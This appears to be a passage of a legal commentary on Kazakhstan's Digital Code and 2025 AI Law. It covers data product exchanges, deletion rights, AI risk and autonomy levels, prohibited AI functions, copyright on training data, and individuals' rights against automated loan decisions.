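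In December 2025 Smyshlyaeva asked the government to consider treating platforms and messengers as "subjects of public interest". Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov replied on 5 February that no such concept exists in legislation, although state bodies already regulate and supervise these services (Mazhilis, 2026). The Code does not introduce the concept. Article 34 calls national digital objects "objects of public interest", but these belong to the state.

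Smyshlyaeva had also asked for the cybersecurity and data protection rules to be applied equally. The reply shows that they do not apply fully equally. The government's uniform cybersecurity requirements apply to state bodies, the quasi-public sector, private systems that connect to state ones and the owners of critical infrastructure. Judging by the reply, a foreign messenger outside those groups has to follow only the personal data law. The government was meanwhile promoting a domestic alternative, Aitu, which it recommends for official communication and which mobile operators carry free of charge.

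A bill on the digital and information security of children could add much firmer duties. Its proposals include parental controls across platforms, filters on content for children, and labelling and verification of apps and games. Platforms might also have to block products that pose a threat. The Astana Times's *Kazakhstan's First AI-Assisted Bill Targets Children's Online Safety* (2026) reports that the bill was still a draft on 26 November and that its supporters had used an AI system to help prepare more than 120 amendments. The bill is before the Kurultai, as parliament is now called, so platforms have no new duties under it yet.

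### Trade in data products

Article 30 creates a category of goods called digital data products, meaning processed, structured data suitable for use or exchange. A table of monthly bread sales by district would be one. Products on a dedicated exchange platform must meet security and quality requirements, come with a description of their contents and terms of use, and contain no personal data that could identify anyone directly or indirectly.

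State bodies and private businesses may both run such exchanges. They have to notify the body responsible for strategic planning and statistics, which keeps a register and monitors them. Article 31(9) bans an exchange from:

- trading raw data, including personal data, unless a law provides otherwise;
- placing or storing data products outside Kazakhstan, if such storage is restricted;
- passing products to third parties without the owner's consent, with exceptions in legislation.

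The ban on foreign storage depends on a restriction that exists elsewhere, so the Code does not itself require an exchange to keep every product in Kazakhstan.

Smyshlyaeva said the trade is in anonymised data and products derived from them, and does not take personal data away from anyone. Article 21(3) supports this by keeping identification records, including those with personal data, out of commercial circulation. But the detailed conditions in Articles 30(4) and 31(9) apply to exchanges, so a company that sells a dataset directly to a single buyer seems to fall outside them and has to look to the personal data law instead.

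### An example: a marketplace customer asks for deletion

Suppose an online marketplace in Almaty has 600,000 customers and sells manufacturers monthly reports on what people buy, by city and age group. A customer closes her account, withdraws her consent and asks the marketplace to delete all her data. She is still waiting for a fridge she ordered and is in dispute with a seller over a faulty kettle.

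The marketplace first has to verify her identity (Article 37(5) of the Code). It then has to consider each type of her data separately, because the answer differs between types.

| Data | Likely result | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, browsing history, marketing preferences | Processing stops within 15 working days, followed by deletion | Code, Article 41; personal data law, Article 8(7) |
| Details of the fridge order | Kept until delivery and payment | Personal data law, Article 8(2) |
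| Invoices with a compulsory retention period | Kept, with access restricted and most other use suspended | Code, Article 41(3) |
| Messages about the kettle | Kept while the seller needs them for the dispute | Code, Article 41(4), first exception |
| Sales reports already issued | Kept, if nobody can identify her from them | Code, Article 41(1) |

She should also write to the sellers. They have her name and address, and Article 8(7) of the personal data law refers to notifying third parties as well as the company that collected the data.

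None of the six exceptions allows the marketplace to keep her full purchase history for the reports that depend on it. A commercial sales report is not state statistics and is unlikely to be scientific research, and the marketplace's wish to earn money from the data is not a third party's interest. Article 41 lets her choose whether to request deletion or anonymisation, so the marketplace can anonymise the history instead of deleting it only if she agrees or if it no longer has a duty to delete.

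The marketplace also needs to check that its reports don't identify anyone, because Article 17 of the personal data law requires anonymisation before a company passes on data for marketing research. A figure for all women over 60 in Almaty will be safe, but a figure for the only wheelchair buyer in a small town may identify her. Replacing names with hashes (fixed-length strings computed from the originals) would not be enough on its own, because the June amendments treat hashing as a security measure separate from anonymisation. If a report identifies her and she has not consented to the transfer, the marketplace must destroy the data within one working day of the violation being confirmed.

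## How do the Code and the 2025 AI Law divide the regulation of AI?

The AI Law regulates AI systems and the people who own, hold or use them. The Code has a few general rules on automated decisions, whether or not AI makes them. Neither has detailed rules for a decision that software alone makes about a person. Both leave that mostly to the 2013 personal data law, which has had an article on the subject since January 2026.

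### Which systems each law covers

The AI Law took effect almost six months before the Code, and the Mazhilis had a text of it on its website by 27 September 2025. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) calls the law the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of five former Soviet states.

The official text of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines AI as the ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results that match or exceed a human's. An AI system runs on one or more models, which are software that can adapt to changing conditions and learn from experience.

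Article 43(1) of the Code is broader. It covers any "algorithmic system", meaning a digital system that makes or influences decisions through automated data processing. For example, a fixed table that gives loan applicants 20 points for a steady job and deducts 10 for a missed payment is an algorithmic system, but it is probably outside the AI Law because it does not learn.

Article 13 of the AI Law gives the digital ministry some control over this boundary by letting it approve the criteria for what counts as an AI system. A ministerial order can therefore change how many systems the AI Law covers in practice, but it can't take a system out of Article 43.

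### What the AI Law requires

Article 17 sorts AI systems into three risk levels, and the owner or holder of a system decides which one applies.

| Risk level | Possible result if the system fails or stops |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Minimal effect on its users |
| Medium | Less effective work by its users, moral harm or material damage |
| High | An emergency, or serious consequences for defence, the economy, infrastructure, users or people's lives |

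This test is based on the effects of a system failing, so it misses much of the harm a system can do while working as intended. A recruitment system that reliably rejected women could count as minimal risk, since little would happen if it stopped. Article 6 of the AI Law would still forbid the discrimination, but the system's risk level would not reflect it.

Article 17 also defines three levels of autonomy. With low autonomy, a human always makes the final choice. With medium autonomy, the system decides but a human can correct or cancel the decision. With high autonomy, human correction is excluded or technically impossible, and the AI Law leaves the special rules for such systems to other laws.

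Article 17(3) prohibits creating or operating systems that can do any of the following:

- manipulate people in ways that distort their behaviour and prevent informed decisions, or push them into harmful ones;
- exploit someone's age, disability, social status or other vulnerability to cause harm;
- assess and classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, unless a law allows it;
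- collect or process personal data unlawfully;
- classify people by biometric data to infer race, political views, religion or similar traits for discriminatory use;
- detect emotions without consent, unless a law allows it;
- create and distribute output that the law prohibits.

Khamidullina and Greshnikov find these bans broadly consistent with European rules. But the third ban is wider than the EU's ban on social scoring, which applies only where the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. Read literally, the Kazakh ban covers ordinary credit scoring, so a lender should be able to name a law that permits it.

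Under Article 18, owners and holders of AI systems must identify and assess risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and update the assessment at least once a year. If they find a risk that a system could perform a prohibited function, they must act immediately, shutting it down if necessary. Article 15 also requires them to secure the system, keep documentation, support users and show them the user agreement in advance. The amount of documentation depends on the system's impact and on a list that the ministry approves.

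An audit under Article 20 follows the general rules for auditing information systems, but also covers the quality and lawfulness of the training data and checks for prohibited functions. The AI Law expressly requires this audit only from owners and holders who want their systems on a list of "trusted" high-risk systems, which government agencies compile for their own industries. Khamidullina and Greshnikov also describe an audit as mandatory for high-risk systems classed as critical infrastructure. Article 17 holds those systems to the state's information security requirements, so this is probably a security audit, which would not necessarily cover training data.

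The ministry keeps a separate register of "trusted digital objects" under Article 32 of the Code. State bodies and state-owned companies must buy from it under the procurement laws. Being on an AI Law list does not by itself put a product on this register, so a company selling AI to the state should check the register first.

**Labelling.** Users must know when AI has produced goods or services (Article 21). Anyone distributing "synthetic results" must also include a machine-readable mark and a warning that is easy to notice. These results are images, video, audio and text that simulate a person's appearance, voice or behaviour, or events that did not happen. They include a fake video of a minister, for example, but probably not an AI-written product description.

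A second law of 17 November, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), extended these duties. Sellers must warn consumers about the risks of goods and services with AI components, and media outlets must include the information the AI Law requires when they distribute AI-made products.

**Copyright and training data.** Under Article 23, a work made with AI gets copyright protection only if a human contributed creatively to it. A prompt can also be protected if it results from human creative work. A developer may train a model on other people's works unless the author or rights holder has prohibited this in machine-readable form. A ministry order sets the procedure for such forms, so an author's ability to refuse depends partly on that order.

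Article 23(4) is less clear. It provides that training does not imply using works in ways that copyright reserves to the author, such as reproduction. This could mean that copying a novel into a training set is not reproduction at all, or that permission to train does not include permission to reproduce. The first reading helps developers, while the second exposes them to claims whenever training involves making a copy.

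### Penalties and compensation

The AI Law contains no fines. Its Article 30 refers to liability under other laws, much as Article 105 of the Code does, and the Code on Administrative Offences sets administrative fines. Khamidullina and Greshnikov, writing in June 2026, considered the fines insignificant for medium and large businesses and thought that banks, telecom operators and digital platforms might lose more from damage to their reputation.

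Compensation follows the Civil Code (Article 24), which has no special rules for harm caused by autonomous systems. A claimant will therefore usually have to prove an unlawful act, fault and a causal link. Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider it virtually impossible to prove the fault of a particular programmer or owner when the harm results from multi-layered machine learning. But they give examples of fault that would be easier to prove, such as a company using a consumer chatbot to assess creditworthiness or never checking its system for bias.

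It may also be hard to know whom to sue. The AI Law imposes duties on owners, holders and users, but does not define developers, distributors or integrators (companies that build a model into someone else's system). Article 8(2) makes everyone involved in creating and operating a system responsible according to their role. Khamidullina and Greshnikov treat this as direct liability, but the article refers to responsibility "as established by the laws", so it probably creates no new grounds for a claim.

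### What the Code adds

The Code has three main provisions on AI. Article 5(3) requires transparency, non-discrimination and user control for algorithmic and automated decisions that affect people's rights. Article 43 covers algorithmic systems and fully automated decisions. Article 100(4), on quality audits, refers to the AI Law.

The only firm rule in Article 43 is the ban on discriminatory decisions in 43(2), which applies to every decision made with an algorithmic system, even if a human approves the result. Article 43(4) gives people subject to fully automated processing three rights: to know that an algorithmic system was used, to get an explanation of the main factors and criteria, and to request a review involving an authorised specialist. The review is available if the decision has legal consequences or could affect the person's rights or legitimate interests.

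But all three rights exist only "in the cases and in the manner" that other legislation sets, and Article 43(5) also leaves the remaining details to legislation.

### An example: a refused loan

Suppose a woman in Astana applies for a loan through her bank's app and is refused 40 seconds later. The bank licenses its scoring model from a software company, and no employee has looked at her application.

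The AI Law gives most of its individual rights to the "user", defined as a person using the system for a specific function or task. The bank clearly fits this definition. The applicant may fit it too, because Article 7(2) gives rights to a user "in relation to whom decisions are made", which would make little sense if only banks were users. Her case would be weaker if she had applied on paper and an employee had typed in her details.

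Being a user would help the applicant only somewhat. She could learn how the automated processing works and that she can object to it. Article 16 also entitles users to explanations of results that affect them and to information about the data behind a decision. But the user agreement and legislation set the procedure for explanations, and the user agreement, which the applicant does not write, limits what information she can get about the data.

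Article 43 of the Code protects the person whom the data concern, so the question of who counts as a user does not arise. However, the article depends on other legislation, and the AI Law does not supply the necessary rules, because its Article 21(4) leaves decisions based solely on automated processing to the personal data law.

The second law of 17 November added Article 19-1 to Kazakhstan's law *On Personal Data and their Protection*. The article prohibits automated processing that creates, changes or ends a person's rights or legitimate interests, unless the person consents or a law provides for it. The company must explain the procedure and its possible consequences, let the person object, and explain how they can protect their rights. It has three working days to consider an objection and report the result.

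The bank needs consent or a legal basis for every applicant, because the same system also approves loans, which clearly creates rights, and the bank can't know the result before the processing starts. This holds even if, as the bank might argue, a refusal changes nothing because the applicant never had a right to a loan. The duties to explain and to consider objections apply in any case, because they cover automated processing generally.

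A bank can easily get consent from someone who wants a loan. It is unclear whether a general consent to data processing covers automated decisions, because Article 8(4), which lists what consent must contain, does not mention them. Khamidullina and Greshnikov say that consent must be explicit, although Article 19-1 does not use that word. A cautious bank would ask for consent to automated decisions separately.

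| What the applicant wants | Can she get it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of how the automated processing works | Yes | Personal data law, Article 19-1(2) |
| An answer to her objection | Yes, within three working days | Personal data law, Article 19-1(3) |
| Correction of wrong data about her | Yes, on request | Personal data law, Article 13 |
| The main reasons for the refusal | Uncertain | Code, Article 43(4); AI Law, Article 16 |
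| A review by a human | Uncertain | Code, Article 43(4); personal data law, Article 19-1(3) |
| A new decision in her favour | No | None of the three laws requires it |

So she has a usable right to object, but no clear right to reasons or to a human reviewer. Her best argument for a human reviewer is that Article 1 of the personal data law defines automated processing as processing without the company's participation, while Article 19-1 requires the company itself to consider the objection. Rerunning the same model and sending her the result is therefore arguably not enough.

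That argument depends on the definition of automated processing, which may have changed. Morgan Lewis lists the term among those redefined in August 2026. Astana Hub's review of the same amendments mentions no change to Article 19-1, so the right to object has probably survived.

If the bank ignores her, she can go to court or complain to the ministry or the Prosecutor's Office, both of which accept complaints about personal data, according to DLA Piper. Under the rules of 12 July that Baker McKenzie describes, a bank must keep logs when it processes restricted-access data. These logs could help show which data the model used.

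The loan applicant would have a stronger case if she could show discrimination, because Article 43(2) of the Code does not depend on other legislation. Article 6 of the AI Law includes property status and place of residence among the prohibited grounds. A lender has to consider what an applicant earns and owns, so "discrimination" here presumably means treating people differently without a good reason. But without an explanation of the main factors, she may be unable to find out that her address counted against her.

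### When does the Code override the AI Law?

Article 43 defers to other legislation, so the Code's precedence rule has little effect here. The AI Law's rights for users and the Code's rights for data subjects can both apply to the same person, and the narrower right does not cancel the broader one.

High-autonomy systems are the most likely source of real conflict between the Code and the AI Law. The AI Law allows for systems whose decisions no human can correct or cancel, subject to special rules in other laws. Article 5(3) of the Code requires user control over automated decisions that affect people's rights. If a later law let such a system make final decisions about benefits or loans, the Code should prevail. However, the Code does not define "control", and a court might accept something weaker than the power to cancel a decision, such as the option not to use the system.

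A second conflict concerns companies that use someone else's AI. Article 8(1) of the AI Law requires owners, holders and users to keep continuous control over a system as far as their role allows. But Article 39(3) of the Code forbids users from interfering with a digital object's operation or modifying it without permission. A bank that found a fault in a licensed scoring model could stop using the model but could not repair it without the owner's permission. Including that permission in the licence would be sensible.

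### The remaining references to "informatization"

Parliament passed the AI Law before it split up the Law on Informatization, so the AI Law uses the older law's terms. For example, the Russian text of Article 1(5) calls an AI system an "object of informatization", whereas the Code would call it a digital system.

The companion law to the Code changed such terms in many other acts, but the AI Law seems to have waited for Law No. 326-VIII of June 2026. Notes in the Russian text that the Republic of Kazakhstan publishes list changes under that law to five provisions:

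- Article 1(5), the definition of an AI system;
- Article 13(1)(6), the ministry's criteria for AI systems;
- Article 17(1), risk levels;
- Article 20(1), audits;
- Article 28(1), state support.

All five used the old terms, so the amendments probably mostly update terminology. They take effect after the same sixty-day period as most of the June law's data provisions, which points to 25 August. The AI Law therefore kept the older terms for about six weeks after the Code took effect.

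Article 17(4) allows open AI systems, meaning those whose architecture and parameters anyone may use and modify, to process legally restricted data only in compliance with "the legislation on informatization". This reference seems to have been overlooked, as the notes show no change to it. It is sensibly read as now referring to that legislation's successors, the Code and the Law on Cybersecurity. Someone could argue that the condition is now empty, but a court is unlikely to accept that removing an old statute also removed the protection for restricted data.

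### State systems and the senators' questions

Under the AI Law, state bodies other than the security and intelligence services must give the operator of a national AI platform access to data and assemble "data libraries" suitable for training models. The platform also offers a controlled environment where AI can be developed and tested for a limited time. Under Article 17(3) of the personal data law, the platform's operator anonymises personal data unless the supplying body has already done so. The duty to give this operator access is separate from the Code's rule on access for the operator of digital government, so a ministry may have to supply data to both operators.

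When senators asked about impact assessments and an independent human-rights audit for such systems, Vice-Minister Mun cited the ministry's expert review and a new functional audit, according to the Senate's transcript.

This reply is only partly convincing, because expert review takes place when a state body plans a system, before anyone can see how its decisions turn out. A system that wrongly refuses benefits to people in one region could also pass a functional audit because it is fast and convenient for most users.

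The AI Law's audit comes closer to what the senators wanted. If an audit under Article 100 of the Code applies the AI Law's criteria, it should detect unlawfully obtained training data and banned functions such as biometric classification for discriminatory purposes. But Article 20 of the AI Law does not mention error rates for different groups, effects on competition, or a general assessment of human rights. It also does not require the auditor to be independent of the body that runs the system. The ministry that would oversee all this is also responsible for promoting digitalisation and AI.

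Article 9(4) of the Code gives citizens one protection against state systems that loan applicants probably lack. It requires "state bodies and organizations" to give reasons for decisions made with digital technology, and it does not depend on other legislation. If "organizations" included private ones, the bank in Astana would owe its applicant reasons too. The word more likely means state organisations, because the article is mainly about the state's use of its powers, but the Russian wording is worth checking before ruling out the broader reading.
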